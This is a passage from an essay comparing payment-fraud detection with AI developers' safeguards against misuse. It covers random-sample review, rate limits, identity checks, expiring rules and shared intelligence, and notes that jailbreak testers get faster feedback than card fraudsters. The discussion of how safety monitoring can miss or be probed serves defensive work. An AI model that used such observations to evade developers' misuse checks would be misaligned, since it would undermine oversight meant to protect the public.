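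AI developers also need to reserve some reviews for random samples. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues expect fraud investigators to ignore requests to check payments that are probably genuine, because each check would leave a riskier payment unchecked. A payment company can accept this because cardholders will report many of the frauds it misses, but an AI developer can't count on such reports.

Rate limits on accounts and devices work against misuse that needs volume. Someone testing stolen card numbers has to try thousands of them, and a distillation campaign has to collect many answers from a model. But a person with a working jailbreak may need only one answer. If 10,000 people each send a single harmful request, a limit of ten requests a day per account stops none of them. Limits on IP addresses also have to allow for business customers, whose servers may pass on requests from thousands of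 people.

**Graded friction** carries over to AI only in part. An AI developer could ask for stronger proof of identity after several flagged requests, or switch the user to a weaker model, before suspending the account. In payments, proof of identity settles most cases because the cardholder is allowed to spend the money, but it doesn't catch the growing number of scams in which customers make the payment themselves. Similarly, verifying an AI user's identity doesn't show what they intend to do with an answer about software flaws. Verification is more useful where permission depends on a person's job, as in Anthropic's programs for security professionals and biologists.

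**Rules that expire** are useful in both fields, but the evidence for renewing them is harder to get in AI. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe investigators who add rules against new frauds and remove those that cause too many false alarms. A rule that blocks every matching payment hides whether those payments were genuine. A payment company could let a small random share through and wait for disputes. Doing this with 1,000 payments of $20 each would risk at most $20,000 plus fees. An AI developer can't release 1,000 suspected weapons answers to see what happens, so reviewers have to read a sample of the blocked requests.

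**Shared intelligence** is the hardest to copy. Visa identifies cards that criminals have tested and alerts the issuing banks so they can secure the accounts before anyone spends the money. A card number is the same at every shop, but attackers can reword a jailbreak. Sharing a jailbreak also reveals the technique to more people, and the conversation around it may be private. Payment details and internet addresses linked to abusive accounts are easier to share. However, shared suspicion can hurt victims, as when banks distrust a shop after an attack. A university whose network an attacker had used could suffer in the same way.

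### Where the comparison fails

Fraudsters face constraints that many jailbreakers don't. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) lists three difficulties for fraudsters trying to work out how a fraud model behaves: they have a limited number of cards, the response to each payment may be delayed, and the model's decisions depend on each card's history. Someone testing a jailbreak can send many prompts from one account and usually knows within seconds whether the model has answered. Charging for refusals and suspending accounts would make testing jailbreaks more expensive, but probably not as expensive as using up stolen cards.

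Payment companies also learn more about their mistakes. Chargebacks, in which a bank reverses a payment that the cardholder disputes, provide labels for many missed frauds. Suppose a fraud system catches 60 of 100 frauds and cardholders dispute 36 of the other 40. The company would estimate its recall at 60/96, or 62.5%, close to the true 60%. If a safety cascade catches 60 of 100 harmful requests and nobody reports the rest, the developer knows only about the 60 it caught.

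Chargeback records are incomplete because some cardholders never notice a small charge. They are also less useful against card testing, which may not involve a successful payment. That is partly why Stripe had to create its own labels. In this respect, card testing resembles AI misuse more closely than ordinary card fraud does.

The biggest difference is in the harm done by a miss. Suppose a shop loses $5 in profit when it wrongly refuses a $50 payment, and $65, including a dispute fee, when it accepts a fraudulent one. It should then refuse the payment if the probability of fraud exceeds 5/(5 + 65), or about 7%. The shop can check these figures against its accounts and refund a cardholder whose money was stolen. A developer that screens for requests for help with biological weapons has to guess how much harm a missed request would do, may never discover that it missed one, and can't take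 back the answer.
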